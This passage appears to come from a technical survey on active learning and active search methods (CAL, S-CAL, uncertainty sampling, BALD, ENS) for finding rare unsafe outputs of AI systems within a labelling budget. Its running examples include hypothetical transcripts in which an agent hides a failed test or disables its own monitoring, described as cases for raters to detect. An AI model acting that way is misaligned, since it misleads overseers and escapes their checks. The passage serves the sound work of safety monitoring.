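
A simple stopping rule has the same weakness. Grossman and Cormack suggest ending a CAL review once reviewers have seen over 1,000 more irrelevant documents than relevant ones. If a pool holds 200 unsafe outputs, raters would stop after about 1,400 labels at most, which fits the budget. But if the search found none of the 200, they would still stop after 1,001 labels.

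### Seeds for unsafe outputs

A developer could seed a search with a known incident, a passage from the safety policy, or an example written for the purpose. Cormack and Grossman tested rough equivalents of all three on the TREC legal tasks. They used a random relevant document to represent one the user already knows about, the best relevant hit from a keyword search, and a synthetic document made from the text of the legal request. On each task, the effort needed to reach 75% recall differed by at most 500 documents among the three seeds. Across their experiments, chance made much more difference than the type of seed.

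An independent study supports this. Byrne, Hofstee and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Active learning model and prior knowledge on discovery time*, simulated a systematic review of 5,920 papers, of which 48 were relevant. They ran ASReview's default method 48 times, each time with a different relevant paper as the seed. The hardest paper to find was reached after screening about 1,318 papers on average, with a standard deviation of only 20. When they varied the model instead, the average was 1,682 and the standard deviation 1,076. The text representation, which is how the model turns text into numbers, mattered more than the classifier. The study covered only one collection, but it suggests that a developer whose search seems stuck should try another text representation as well as another seed.

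The choice of seed may matter more for AI outputs than it did in these tests. A legal request about fantasy football mentions teams, players and gambling, as do the relevant emails, but a policy that forbids "facilitating fraud" may share no words with a letter in which a scammer poses as someone's grandson. A known incident would provide a seed with real wording, but developers only have one for failures that somebody has already noticed. For other failures, they would have to write an example, such as a transcript in which an agent hides a failed test, and hope that it resembles real cases.

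It therefore seems sensible to use several seeds. Cormack and Grossman suggest adding new ones when a search gets stuck, or to make sure it covers every aspect of a topic. A keyword search can supply seeds even if it misses most unsafe outputs, as long as the developer uses it to add outputs to the review and not to exclude the rest.

*Tradeoffs in sampling and search for early stage interactive text classification* reports simulations in which using text search to find rare examples for a classifier did not make it generalise worse. But labels that people gather by searching, including seeds, give biased estimates of a classifier's performance.

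### Following one kind of unsafe output

Some lawyers had another objection to keyword seeds and wanted random seed sets instead. They argued that if the seed set doesn't represent every kind of relevant document, the ranker will favour the kinds it started with and miss the others.

Cormack and Grossman reply that random samples are also biased, towards common kinds of document. They imagine a collection of 1,000,000 emails and 100,000 spreadsheets, with 1% of each relevant. A random sample of 1,100 documents would contain about ten relevant emails and, on average, one relevant spreadsheet. The sample would have a 37% chance of containing no relevant spreadsheets, and a ranker trained on it might then learn to treat all spreadsheets as irrelevant. A reviewer could use a keyword search to find relevant spreadsheets.

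They also doubt that an early bias could survive a full CAL review. Once reviewers have read the easy documents, the highest-scoring ones left must be of other kinds, and each new kind that a reviewer labels relevant helps the ranker find more like it. *Multi-Faceted Recall of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) reports simulations in which CAL achieved high recall on each facet of a topic as well as overall.

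The point about random samples is convincing, and it is stronger when unsafe outputs are very rare. The argument about continued review depends on reviewers continuing until the easy documents run out. A legal team can do that, but a developer with 2,000 labels may not get that far. Suppose a pool contains 5,000 near-identical phishing emails and 50 transcripts in which an agent disables its own monitoring. If the search starts from a phishing email, CAL could spend all 2,000 labels on phishing at almost perfect precision, and raters would never see the 50 transcripts.

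The developer could avoid this by grouping near-copies before review and giving each known kind of harm its own seed and its own share of the budget. That would not help with kinds of harm nobody has thought of, like the grandson letter in the small pool. CAL might eventually reach them through chains of shared wording or a lucky high score, but it has no step designed to find them.

### S-CAL, for when there are too many to read

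Because people read every relevant document that CAL finds, the labelling effort grows with the number of relevant documents. In *Scalability of Continuous Active Learning for Reliable High-Recall Text Classification*, Cormack and Grossman (2016) accept that this restricts CAL to rare, high-stakes classes such as legal evidence and security threats, where the effort is justified. Serious misuse of an AI system is probably such a class. A failure that occurs in 2% of outputs is too common, because a pool of 10 million outputs would contain 200,000 cases to read.

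Their alternative is *scalable continuous active learning*, or S-CAL, which limits the number of labels per batch. *Systems and methods for a scalable continuous active learning approach*, a patent on the method, describes a system that takes a large random sample of the collection and begins as Auto TAR does, with a seed, 100 provisional labels and a batch size that grows by a tenth each round. People label every document in a batch until the batch size exceeds a cap *n*, after which they label only *n* documents drawn at random from each batch. When the system has worked through the whole sample, the final ranker classifies the entire collection.

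The labelled documents are a random sample of each batch, so they also give a rough estimate of how many relevant documents the batch contains. If a batch has *B* documents, and people label *b* of them and find *r* relevant, the running estimate of relevant documents goes up by *r* × *B*/*b*. For example, if raters label 30 outputs from a batch of 1,000 and 12 are unsafe, the estimate rises by 400. The system uses the final total to estimate prevalence and to set a score cut-off for the user's chosen level of recall.

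With a cap of 30, working through a million outputs takes about 102 rounds and 2,700 labels. Ten million would take only about 720 more labels, because the batches keep growing while the number of labels per batch stays capped. The number of labels grows with the logarithm of the sample size.

Cormack and Grossman tested S-CAL in 2026 with a fixed budget of 2,000 labels, on 45,004 documents from an archive of the opioid industry. About 7.3% were relevant. They compared it with a commercial active learning tool whose users had labelled 34,409 of the documents. When the software made the final decision about what was relevant, S-CAL outperformed the commercial tool and roughly matched a language-model reviewer. Of the documents that either S-CAL or a subject expert marked relevant, both marked 36%, slightly more than the 32% for the expert and the human reviewers whose labels trained S-CAL.

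For AI outputs, S-CAL's main drawback is that people never read most of the pool it classifies. The classifications are fine for estimating how common a failure is or for training a filter, but they are less useful to someone who has to decide whether to close each of several hundred accounts.

S-CAL also loses much of its advantage when unsafe outputs are very rare. In a batch of 10,000 with five unsafe outputs, 30 random labels would almost certainly find none of them, and the estimate would not change. If raters did find one, the estimate would rise by 333. The cap applies only once the estimated number of unsafe outputs exceeds one, so until the search has found something, raters must label every output in each batch, and the batches keep growing.

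## Uncertainty sampling, which reviews the least certain cases first

Uncertainty sampling sends raters the outputs that the current model classifies with the least confidence. Raters read an output if the model puts the chance that it is unsafe near 50%, and skip it if the model puts that chance at 1% or 99%. The rest of the loop is the same as before. The rule suits a developer who mainly wants a good classifier, such as a filter for millions of future replies.

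### Measures of uncertainty

Suppose the model gives each output a probability for every class, such as safe, fraud and violence. Let *p*₁ be the highest of these probabilities and *p*₂ the second highest. Three common measures need only one model:

- Least confidence is 1 − *p*₁, and raters get the outputs with the highest values.
- Margin is *p*₁ − *p*₂, and raters get the outputs with the lowest values.
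- Entropy is −Σ *p*(*c*) log *p*(*c*), summed over the classes *c*. It peaks when all classes are equally likely, and raters get the outputs with the highest values.

*Query by committee* trains several models on the same labels and picks the outputs on which they disagree. The *vote entropy* is −Σ (*V*(*c*)/*M*) log (*V*(*c*)/*M*), where *V*(*c*) is the number of the *M* models that vote for class *c*. Attenberg and Provost weight each class's term, so a developer can favour outputs that some models assign to the rare class.

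Votes ignore how confident each model is. BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, takes confidence into account:

BALD = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions

One measure of uncertainty is high when the models are each confident but contradict one another. Training several large models takes a lot of compute, so *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) uses the usual shortcut of running one neural network several times with random parts of it switched off.

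In the invented example below, four models score five chatbot replies. All four assign the same probabilities to the sales email, and they also agree on the garbled reply and the grandson letter. For the crime story, two models assign 0.48 to safe and 0.36 to fraud, while the other two assign 0.40 to safe and 0.44 to fraud. For the invoice, three models assign 0.96 to safe, and the fourth assigns 0.04. The first three measures use the average of the four models' probabilities. Bold marks the reply that each measure picks.

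| Reply | Safe / fraud / violence | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy | Vote entropy | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales email that exaggerates | 0.51 / 0.49 / 0 | 0.49 | **0.02** | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Story in which a swindler threatens someone | 0.44 / 0.40 / 0.16 | **0.56** | 0.04 | 1.02 | **0.69** | 0.004 |
| Garbled, half-translated reply | 0.46 / 0.27 / 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.19 | **1.06** | 0 | 0 |
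| Invoice with new bank details | 0.73 / 0.27 / 0 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.56 | **0.42** |
| Letter from a pretend grandson who needs cash | 0.98 / 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |

Margin picks the sales email because it considers only the gap between the top two classes, which is smallest for that email. Entropy picks the garbled reply, whose probabilities are the most evenly spread. BALD picks the invoice because the models disagree most about it. No measure picks the grandson letter, a fraud that all four models classify as safe with high confidence.

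*RareGAN* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2022) points out that least confidence, margin and entropy always rank outputs in the same order when there are only two classes, such as safe and unsafe. All three then pick the outputs with probabilities nearest 0.5.

### What a label near the boundary is worth

If a million outputs are in a line and every output to the right of some unknown point is unsafe, labeling the middle output shows which half contains that point. Repeating this on the remaining outputs locates the point exactly after about 20 labels. After 1,000 labels on randomly chosen outputs, about 2,000 outputs would still be in doubt.

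Real classifiers work in far more than one dimension, but a similar result can hold. *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (Lewis and Gale, 1994) cites a proof by Freund and colleagues that, with a form of query by committee, error falls exponentially as the number of labels grows. The proof assumes that the labels contain no mistakes and that a perfect classifier exists, and neither assumption is likely to hold for safety labels.

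Uncertainty sampling helps less when unsafe outputs are rare. Suppose the million outputs include only 200 unsafe ones, side by side somewhere in the line. The middle output will almost certainly be labeled "safe", which doesn't show which side the unsafe stretch is on. Raters might have to check every 200th output, up to 5,000 in all, to find the stretch. Uncertainty sampling helps only after that, when they can find both ends with about 16 more labels.

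### Training a classifier and finding items

The goal of a literature review is to find relevant papers rather than to train a classifier. For one such review, *Searching for Test Case Prioritization Schemes* (Yu, Carver and colleagues, 2019) used an active learning tool to screen 470 of 8,349 search results and kept 242. A later manual check found 27 relevant papers that the tool had missed. These had a different mix of subjects but did not change the review's conclusions.

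Lewis and Gale, who introduced uncertainty sampling for text, tested whether it trains a better classifier than relevance feedback does. They used 371,454 headlines from the Associated Press and set aside 51,991 of them for testing. The task was to recognise ten rare categories, such as stories about Burma or savings bonds. Each run began with three random headlines from the category, then added four labelled headlines in each of 249 rounds. Uncertainty sampling chose headlines with probabilities near 0.5, taking two from just above and two from just below so that exact duplicates couldn't fill the batch. Relevance feedback chose the four highest-scoring headlines. The table shows each classifier's average F1 on the test headlines and the F1 after training on all 319,463 remaining headlines.

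| Category | Prevalence | Uncertainty sampling, 999 labels | Relevance feedback, 999 labels | All 319,463 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tickertalk | 0.07% | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| boxoffice | 0.10% | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| bonds | 0.15% | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| nielsens | 0.16% | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| burma | 0.16% | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| dukakis | 0.20% | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| ireland | 0.24% | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
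| quayle | 0.25% | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| budget | 0.37% | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| hostages | 0.49% | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

Uncertainty sampling produced a better classifier than relevance feedback in all ten categories. Lewis and Gale note that its lead was smaller in the rarer categories, though the Burma category is a large exception. They think relevance feedback trains classifiers poorly because it tends to choose redundant examples and gets worse as the classifier improves.

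Lewis and Gale's result doesn't contradict Cormack and Grossman's 2014 comparison, where relevance feedback had a slight lead over uncertainty sampling, because the two studies measured different things. Cormack and Grossman counted the documents people had to read to reach 75% recall, while Lewis and Gale measured how well the finished classifier classified new headlines.

Lewis and Gale also report that random sampling sometimes needed 500 times as many labels to reach the same F1. That figure probably overstates the advantage of uncertainty sampling. In six categories, training on 999 chosen labels gave better results than training on all 319,463, which suggests a problem with training on the full set. Lewis and Gale suspect that their method kept too many word features when given a lot of data.

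The bigger caveat for unsafe outputs is the three starting examples, which Lewis and Gale drew at random from the category. A developer can't do that before knowing which outputs are unsafe. When the three examples were unrepresentative, uncertainty sampling took a long time to find more of the category. Even the rarest category was more than three times as common as unsafe outputs in the earlier million-output pool (0.02%).

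### How rarity misleads the boundary

When unsafe outputs are very rare, uncertainty sampling can go wrong as follows:

1. The developer starts with a few unsafe examples, mostly of one kind, such as fake bank emails.
2. The classifier fits a boundary around them. Anything that looks different scores as safe, including other kinds of unsafe output.
3. The outputs nearest the boundary resemble fake bank emails, but most are harmless, such as real bank notices and warnings about scams.
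4. Raters label these safe, and the next classifier draws the boundary more tightly around the original kind.
5. The grandson letter still scores 2%, too far from the boundary for raters to see it.

To illustrate step 3, suppose that 1% of the safe outputs in the million-output pool and half of the 200 unsafe ones score between 0.4 and 0.6. That range then contains about 10,000 safe outputs and 100 unsafe ones. Raters who label 2,000 outputs from it would find about 20 unsafe ones, and none of the 100 unsafe outputs outside the range.

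*AnchorAL* (Lesci and Vlachos, 2024) calls this *path dependence* because the first boundary determines which labels the developer collects later. Attenberg and Provost saw signs of it in a collection of newsgroup posts where ordinary posts outnumbered the class sought by about 80 to 1. With uncertainty sampling, the classifier improved quickly at first and then stalled. Groups of rare-class posts kept roughly the same scores between rounds, and some were in regions where the classifier was confident that posts were ordinary. The classifier improved again only after raters had reviewed many posts it was less certain about.

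*Learning on the Border* (Ertekin, Huang and colleagues, 2007) takes the opposite view, arguing that active learning can solve class imbalance because it gives the learner more balanced classes. This makes sense when the classifier's probabilities are accurate, since about half of the outputs that score 0.5 would then be unsafe, however rare unsafe outputs are in the pool. But a classifier trained on only a handful of unsafe examples is unlikely to have accurate probabilities.

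Silcock and Löwe's experiments show both outcomes. In each of their two tasks, the target class made up 1% to 1.3% of the items, and the starting examples left out part of it. In the news task, the target was articles on world affairs or sport, and the starting set had no sport articles. In the hate speech task, the target was social media comments that attacked a religious group, and the only such attacks in the starting set were on Muslims. Each run began with 50 target and 50 other examples and added 1,000 labels in batches of 100. The table gives averages over 25 runs. "Recall on omitted kinds" is the share of test items from the left-out groups that the final classifier recognised.

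| Method | News: F1 | News: recall on omitted kinds | Hate speech: F1 | Hate speech: recall on omitted kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.41 | 56% | 0.13 | 17% |
| Least confidence | 0.73 | 90% | 0.06 | 2% |
| BALD | 0.68 | 87% | 0.10 | 9% |
| Discriminative active learning | 0.63 | 91% | 0.16 | 55% |

Least-confidence sampling performed excellently on the news task, where the missing sport articles caused no problems, but it did worse than random sampling on the hate speech task. Silcock and Löwe suggest that the results differed because of how well the classifier could separate the target class. Of the unlabelled items the classifier assigned to the target class, 50% to 60% belonged there on the news task, compared with about 10% on the hate speech task.

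The biased start can't be the whole explanation. The classifier trained with least confidence also recognised only 10% of the attacks on Muslims, the kind in its starting examples, while the one trained with random sampling recognised 49%. When Silcock and Löwe drew the starting examples from all the religious groups, the least-confidence classifier still recognised only 5% of the target comments. Yet least confidence had found 69 new examples of hate speech in the biased runs, while random sampling would be expected to find about ten. One possible reason is that most of its other labels went to harmless comments that resembled hate speech, and these made the classifier flag too few comments.

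Many unsafe outputs probably resemble the hate speech task more than the news task, because whether they are harmful often depends on intent and context. But the hate speech result comes from one dataset and one small language model, and every method's precision on it was below 20%. A stronger model might separate the classes well enough for uncertainty sampling to work.

### Exploring away from the boundary

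One remedy is to spend part of the budget on outputs unlike those that raters have already labelled. Kazerouni, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Active Learning for Skewed Data Sets*, make each selection by margin with probability *p*, and otherwise explore. They explore either at random or by choosing the unlabelled item *x* with the lowest value of

*s*(*x*) = Σ exp(−distance(*x*, *z*) / δ)

where the sum runs over every labelled item *z*, and δ sets how far a label's influence reaches. An item surrounded by labelled ones gets a high value, and an isolated item gets a low one.

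They tested this on 100,000 artificial data points in 300 clusters. Ten clusters made up the rare class, which was 0.5% of the points. With *p* = 0.5 and the distance rule, fewer than 2,000 labels matched what margin sampling achieved with 14,000. On images of handwritten digits with a prevalence of 1.5%, the advantage was clear at about 3,000 labels and then became marginal. The advantage disappeared when the two classes were equally common.

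The sevenfold saving is probably close to a best case. Kazerouni and colleagues tried 11 values of *p* and reported the best, which a developer with one budget can't do. The artificial data also came in neat clusters, so one label could reveal a whole group. At a prevalence of 0.02%, random exploration would rarely find an unsafe output, and the distance rule would do better only if unsafe outputs stood out from the unusual but harmless ones.

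Discriminative active learning, the best method on the hate speech task, explores by training a second model to tell labelled items from unlabelled ones. Raters get the items that this model scores as most likely to be unlabelled, regardless of the classifier's own estimate of what is unsafe. On hate speech, it found 101 target comments, 94 of them from the omitted groups. Exploration made it less effective on the easier news task, where it found 83 target articles and least confidence found 219. Another method that picks items far from the labelled ones did no better than random sampling on the omitted hate speech, so distance alone isn't enough.

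AnchorAL narrows the pool before applying any of these rules. In each round, it chooses up to ten varied labelled examples, called anchors, from each class and retrieves the 50 unlabelled items most similar to each anchor. With two classes, uncertainty sampling then chooses from at most 1,000 items. New anchors bring in a different part of the pool each round, so the search is less likely to stay near one part of the decision boundary.

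Lesci and Vlachos tested AnchorAL on four tasks, including one on agriculture in an Amazon dataset, where the target class makes up 0.09% of examples. They scored each method by the area under its F1 curve, which is larger when a method reaches a high F1 early. With the same number of labels on the agriculture task, AnchorAL scored 64.9, compared with 54.3 for a method that draws a random subset of the pool and 63.7 for one that keeps the neighbours of every labelled item. AnchorAL scored higher than the neighbour method on one of the other three tasks and lower on two. Its clearest advantage is speed. Selection on the agriculture task took about 4 minutes, compared with 85 for the neighbour method.

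The test doesn't show whether AnchorAL gets more out of each label than plain uncertainty sampling on the agriculture task, because each run had a six-hour limit and scoring the whole pool was so slow that the plain version stopped after 475 labels. AnchorAL also looks for items similar to known examples, so it could still miss a kind of harm that resembles none of them.

### When people should search instead

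Attenberg and Provost varied the rarity of science pages in a web directory from one in five to one in 10,000. At one in 10,000, neither random nor uncertainty sampling could reliably find a single science page within 10,000 labels. Their solution is to have people search for examples of the rare class.

Searching for an example may cost more than labelling one. On the newsgroup posts, search and uncertainty sampling gave equal value when finding an example cost about eight times as much as labelling one. In practice, crowd workers found several hundred rare web pages, each at about twice the cost of labelling a page. Almost any random page belongs to the common class, so people need to search only for the rare one, which could halve the cost.

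The eightfold figure comes from one dataset and the same simulated searchers as before, so it probably makes searching look better than it is. Real searchers presumably need more effort to find each case as the obvious ones run out.

Attenberg and Provost tested a policy that combines the two methods. It starts with searching, tracks how much accuracy improves per unit of effort, and switches to uncertainty sampling when the gain falls below a threshold. On the newsgroup posts, with finding one example by search counted as equal to labeling eight, the policy reached high accuracy with far less effort than either method alone. For a safety classifier, the equivalent would be to collect varied examples of each known harm first, then use uncertainty sampling to settle the borderline cases.

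### Ambiguity that more labels cannot remove

A score near 0.5 can mean that the classifier has seen too few similar examples, or that the output is a borderline case on which careful raters disagree. More labels can remove the first kind of uncertainty, which researchers call *epistemic* or reducible, but not the second, which they call *aleatoric* or irreducible.

The exaggerated sales email could be a case of irreducible uncertainty. Suppose half of all raters would call it fraud. After four labels on near-identical emails, the estimated share who say "fraud" has a standard error of 25 percentage points. After 100 labels, the standard error is 5 points. The estimate is much more precise, but the classifier's score is still about 0.5, so least confidence, margin and entropy will keep selecting similar emails for review. If the pool contains thousands of them, they could use up much of the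 budget.

BALD was designed to avoid this. The entropy of the average prediction measures total uncertainty, and the average entropy of the separate predictions estimates the part that would remain even if the developer knew which model was right. BALD is the difference, which is the part that a label could help remove. For the sales email, total uncertainty is 0.69 and BALD is 0, because all four models agree that it is close to an even split. For the invoice, total uncertainty is lower, at 0.58, but 0.42 of it comes from disagreement between the models, so a label there should teach the classifier more.

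The separation depends on the quality of the committee. Models trained on the same few examples can make the same mistake, which is why BALD is also 0 for the grandson letter. Even when the models agree on 0.5, raters may not split evenly, because the models may all lack a feature, such as the earlier part of the conversation, that would make the answer obvious to a person.

On Silcock and Löwe's hate speech task, BALD did better than least confidence but worse than random sampling, so separating the two kinds of uncertainty did not make up for the rarity of hate speech. The experiment could not test how well BALD avoids ambiguous comments because the simulated rater gave each comment one fixed answer.

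The developer can check this more directly by having several raters label a sample of the outputs that keep scoring near 0.5. If the raters agree, the classifier needs more examples like these. If they disagree, the safety policy may be unclear, and rewriting the rule on exaggerated sales claims could settle more cases than another hundred labels. If they disagree because their values differ, the developer can train the classifier to predict the share of raters who would object, so that 0.5 is the correct score for an output that half of them would object to.

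## Active search, which plans for the whole budget

Relevance feedback and uncertainty sampling both choose the next batch from the current scores, regardless of how many labels remain. *Active search* plans for the whole budget. It sometimes uses a label on an output that is probably safe, because the rater's answer would show where to use the remaining labels.

*Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2012) sets out the standard version of active search. A pool contains some unknown targets, which here are the unsafe outputs. The searcher requests a fixed number of labels, one at a time, and is scored on how many targets it finds. An accurate classifier is useful only if it helps find more targets. *Active Covering* (2021) studies the reverse problem of finding every target with as few labels as possible, which is close to total recall.

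### The optimal policy

A *policy* is a rule for choosing the next output to label. Let *D* be the labels so far and *p*(*x* | *D*) the probability that output *x* is unsafe, given those labels. Let *V*(*D*, *ℓ*) be the number of further unsafe outputs that the best possible policy finds, on average, with *ℓ* labels left. With no labels left, *V* is 0. Otherwise *V*(*D*, *ℓ*) is the largest value, over all unlabelled outputs *x*, of

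*p*(*x* | *D*) + *p*(*x* | *D*) × *V*(*D* and "*x* is unsafe", *ℓ* − 1) + (1 − *p*(*x* | *D*)) × *V*(*D* and "*x* is safe", *ℓ* − 1)

The first term is the chance that *x* is a find. The other two give the value of the remaining labels after the answer about *x* has changed the other probabilities. The optimal policy picks the *x* with the highest total.

With one label left, only the first term remains, so the best choice is the output most likely to be unsafe. The *greedy*, or one-step, policy applies this rule every time, as if each label were the last. Relevance feedback is this same policy, so CAL is a greedy search whose ranker supplies the probabilities.

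In theory those probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that 10% of the outputs scored at 10% are unsafe. The greedy policy works without calibration as long as the scores put the outputs in the right order. It would choose the same outputs if every score were twice as high as it should be. But planning further ahead involves adding and multiplying the probabilities, so their actual values matter.

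### A group worth testing

Suppose a pool holds many unrelated outputs, each unsafe with probability 0.10. It also holds 20 near-identical outputs, which are all unsafe with probability 0.06 and otherwise all safe.

With one label left, the rater should read an unrelated output, because 0.10 is more than 0.06. With ten left, the greedy policy still picks unrelated outputs and finds 10 × 0.10 = 1.0 unsafe ones on average. The alternative is to label one member of the group first. If it is unsafe, the other nine labels go to the rest of the group and all ten are finds. If it is safe, the nine go to unrelated outputs. The average is

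0.06 × 10 + 0.94 × 9 × 0.10 = 0.6 + 0.846 ≈ 1.45

| Labels left | Average finds, greedy | Average finds, testing the group first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 2.99 |

When at least two labels remain, testing the group finds more unsafe outputs on average than the greedy policy does. But in 94% of cases the group is safe, and the searcher finds slightly fewer unsafe outputs than the greedy policy would have. If the pool held ten such groups, the best plan would be to test them one after another until one proved unsafe, keeping the last label for an unrelated output if none did. That would find 2.8 unsafe outputs on average.

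### How much a short-sighted policy can lose

Computing the exact optimal policy takes about (2*n*)^*ℓ* operations for a pool of *n* outputs and a budget of *ℓ* labels. For a million outputs and three labels, that is 8 × 10^18 operations. Researchers therefore use policies that look only a few steps ahead, as if the search ended there.

Garnett and colleagues tried this on 38,079 computer science papers, where the targets were papers from NIPS, a machine learning conference. With 500 labels, the greedy policy found 167 targets on average, looking two steps ahead found 180, and looking three steps ahead found 187. Random choice would have found about 29. Looking even two or three steps ahead was practical only because the program skipped papers whose probability of being a target was too low for them to be the best choice. This cut the time for one three-step choice from about 146 days to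 15 seconds.

In this test the gain from looking further ahead was modest, but Garnett and colleagues prove that it can be arbitrarily large. A policy that looks *ℓ* steps ahead counts at most *ℓ* finds, so it values a group of *ℓ* outputs the same as a group of 1,000 and will choose the small group if that is slightly more likely to be unsafe. Suppose the budget is 1,000 labels and the pool contains many groups of 1,000 outputs, each group unsafe with probability 0.06, plus the unrelated outputs, each unsafe with probability 0.10. The greedy policy finds 100 unsafe outputs on average. A searcher who tests one group after another needs about 17 labels to hit an unsafe group and finds about 984 unsafe outputs. With lower probabilities and larger budgets, the ratio grows without limit.

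There is also no fast method that always comes close to the optimum. Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2017) prove in *Efficient Nonmyopic Active Search* that no *polynomial-time* policy can guarantee any constant fraction of the optimal number of finds. (Polynomial time means that the computation grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.) Their proof constructs pools in which a small hidden set of items encodes the location of a large group of targets. A fast policy will almost certainly never find the hidden set, and without it the policy can't distinguish those targets from the other items.

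This result covers the worst case, and real pools are unlikely to be such perfect puzzles. With more structure, guarantees are possible for at least one related problem. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) studies a searcher who can keep generating answers from a language model, scores each one with little effort, and runs more laborious checks until an answer passes. If a higher score never means a lower chance of passing, the paper's method takes at most 154 times the optimal effort on average, and it needs no other information about the scores. The paper also shows that some assumption of this kind is necessary. The bound is loose, but on competitive programming problems the method took 5.5 times less effort than the least laborious fixed plan that always succeeded. A developer who needs a first unsafe example to start a search faces much the same problem.

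### Treating the rest of the budget as one batch

Jiang and colleagues' own policy, *efficient nonmyopic search* (ENS), makes one simplifying assumption. It evaluates each candidate as if, after the next label, the searcher had to spend the whole remaining budget at once. The best final batch is then easy to find, because it consists of the outputs with the highest probabilities. The score of a candidate *x* with *ℓ* labels left is

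*p*(*x* | *D*) + the average, over the two possible labels of *x*, of the sum of the *ℓ* − 1 highest probabilities after that label

In the example with ten labels, an unrelated output scores 0.10 + 9 × 0.10 = 1.0. A member of the group scores 0.06 + 0.06 × 9 + 0.94 × 0.9 = 1.45, so ENS picks the group. With ten such groups, ENS would still score a member at 1.45, well below the true value of 2.8, because it leaves out the chance to test another group after a miss, but it would still make the right choice. ENS recalculates the scores after each real label, with one fewer label left, so it explores less as the budget runs down, and its last two choices are always optimal.

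The probabilities come from a simple *nearest-neighbour* model, in which an item's probability depends on the labels of the items most similar to it. In the version that Garnett and colleagues used, it is

(0.1 + number of unsafe labelled neighbours) / (1 + number of labelled neighbours)

An output with no labelled neighbours gets a 0.1 probability of being unsafe, and one with three labelled neighbours, two of them unsafe, gets 2.1/4, or 0.53. Each label changes the probabilities of only a few other outputs, which keeps the planning fast.

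Jiang and colleagues also tested ENS on a slightly larger set of papers and on two scientific problems. One was to find alloys that can form metallic glass, a tough and wear-resistant material. The other was to find chemical compounds that bind to a given protein, mixed with 100,000 presumed inactive ones. They ran this second test for 120 proteins, with two ways of describing each compound. Every search began with one known target. The table shows the average number of targets found with 500 labels.

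| Task | Items in the pool | Share that are targets | Greedy | Two steps ahead | ENS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS papers | 39,788 | 5.5% | 141 | 155 | 189 |
| Metallic glasses | 118,678 | 4% | 450 | 452 | 466 |
| Drug compounds, first description | about 100,000 | 0.2% to 1.5% | 289 | 297 | 303 |
| Drug compounds, second description | about 100,000 | 0.2% to 1.5% | 255 | 261 | 276 |

ENS performed best every time. Its lead over the greedy policy was 34% on the papers but only 4% to 8% on the alloys and compounds. The 34% may overstate its advantage, since the greedy policy had found 167 papers in the 2012 test, with almost the same pool and the same budget. These results fit the TREC evidence that relevance feedback is hard to beat. They also show that searching adaptively matters more than whether the search is greedy or planned. A classifier trained on about 5,000 random compounds,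 ten times the budget, found only 189 and 134 active ones among its top 500 picks.

ENS has to know the budget because it uses early labels to explore so that it can find more later. On the papers, it trailed the greedy policy for the first 80 labels. After 500 labels, it had found 189 papers when it planned for 500 labels and 163 when it planned for 900. A review that ends early therefore wastes some of the exploration. Live monitoring has no fixed end, so the developer would have to pick a planning period.

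### Labels that arrive in batches

Raters usually work in parallel, so the ranker must choose many outputs before it sees any of their labels. Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery*, measured how much this hurts search performance on ten of the drug problems, again with 500 labels.

| Batch size | Targets found, greedy | Targets found, ENS for batches |
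|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 | 295 |
| 5 | 268 | 301 |
| 50 | 240 | 281 |
| 100 | 208 | 264 |

Batches of five did no real harm, but with batches of 100 the greedy policy found almost a quarter fewer targets. ENS found about a tenth fewer, and its lead grew to 27%. The top 100 scores often belong to similar items, so a greedy batch can use dozens of labels where one would have been enough. A version of ENS that needs less compute fills the batch one item at a time, assuming after each choice that the item is not a target. This lowers the scores of its neighbours and spreads out the batch. This version found 241 targets with batches of 100. For a team of raters, the batch results are probably a stronger argument for planning than the results with single labels.

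Planning can also use a cheaper, less reliable labeller. In *Nonmyopic Multifidelity Active Search*, Nguyen, Modiri and Garnett (2021) count only the targets that the expensive labeller confirms, and they use the cheaper one where its answer could change what the expensive one reviews. Suppose the lowest chance of being unsafe among the outputs due for human review is 30%, and the cheaper labeller flags 80% of unsafe outputs and 10% of safe ones. A flag would raise another output's chance from 10% to 47%, enough to replace the lowest-ranked output in the review. An output with a 1% chance would rise only to about 7% if flagged, so checking it would be pointless.

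### Rewarding new kinds of target

So far every find has counted the same, so a policy has good reason to spend the whole budget on near-identical phishing emails if the pool holds enough of them. Nguyen and Garnett (2023), in *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery*, divide the targets into classes and make each further find in a class worth less than the one before. If the search has found *m*(*c*) targets of class *c*, the total value is

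Σ *f*(*m*(*c*)), summed over the target classes

where *f* rises ever more slowly. Their usual choice is *f*(*m*) = log(1 + *m*). With one label left, the best output is the one with the highest expected gain:

Σ *p*(*c*) × [*f*(*m*(*c*) + 1) − *f*(*m*(*c*))]

where *p*(*c*) is the probability that the output belongs to class *c*. Suppose raters have found 100 phishing emails and no transcripts in which an agent disables its own monitoring. Another phishing email is worth log(102/101), or about 0.01, and a first transcript is worth log 2, or 0.69. An output that is 90% likely to be phishing then has an expected gain of 0.009, and one with a 2% chance of being such a transcript has a gain of 0.014. The rater gets the second.

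With more labels left, the policy scores each candidate in four steps:

1. Take each label that the candidate might receive, and update the probabilities accordingly.
2. Build a batch as large as the remaining budget, adding the output with the highest expected gain each time.
3. Value the batch by applying *f* to the expected number of finds in each class.
4. Average these values over the candidate's possible labels.

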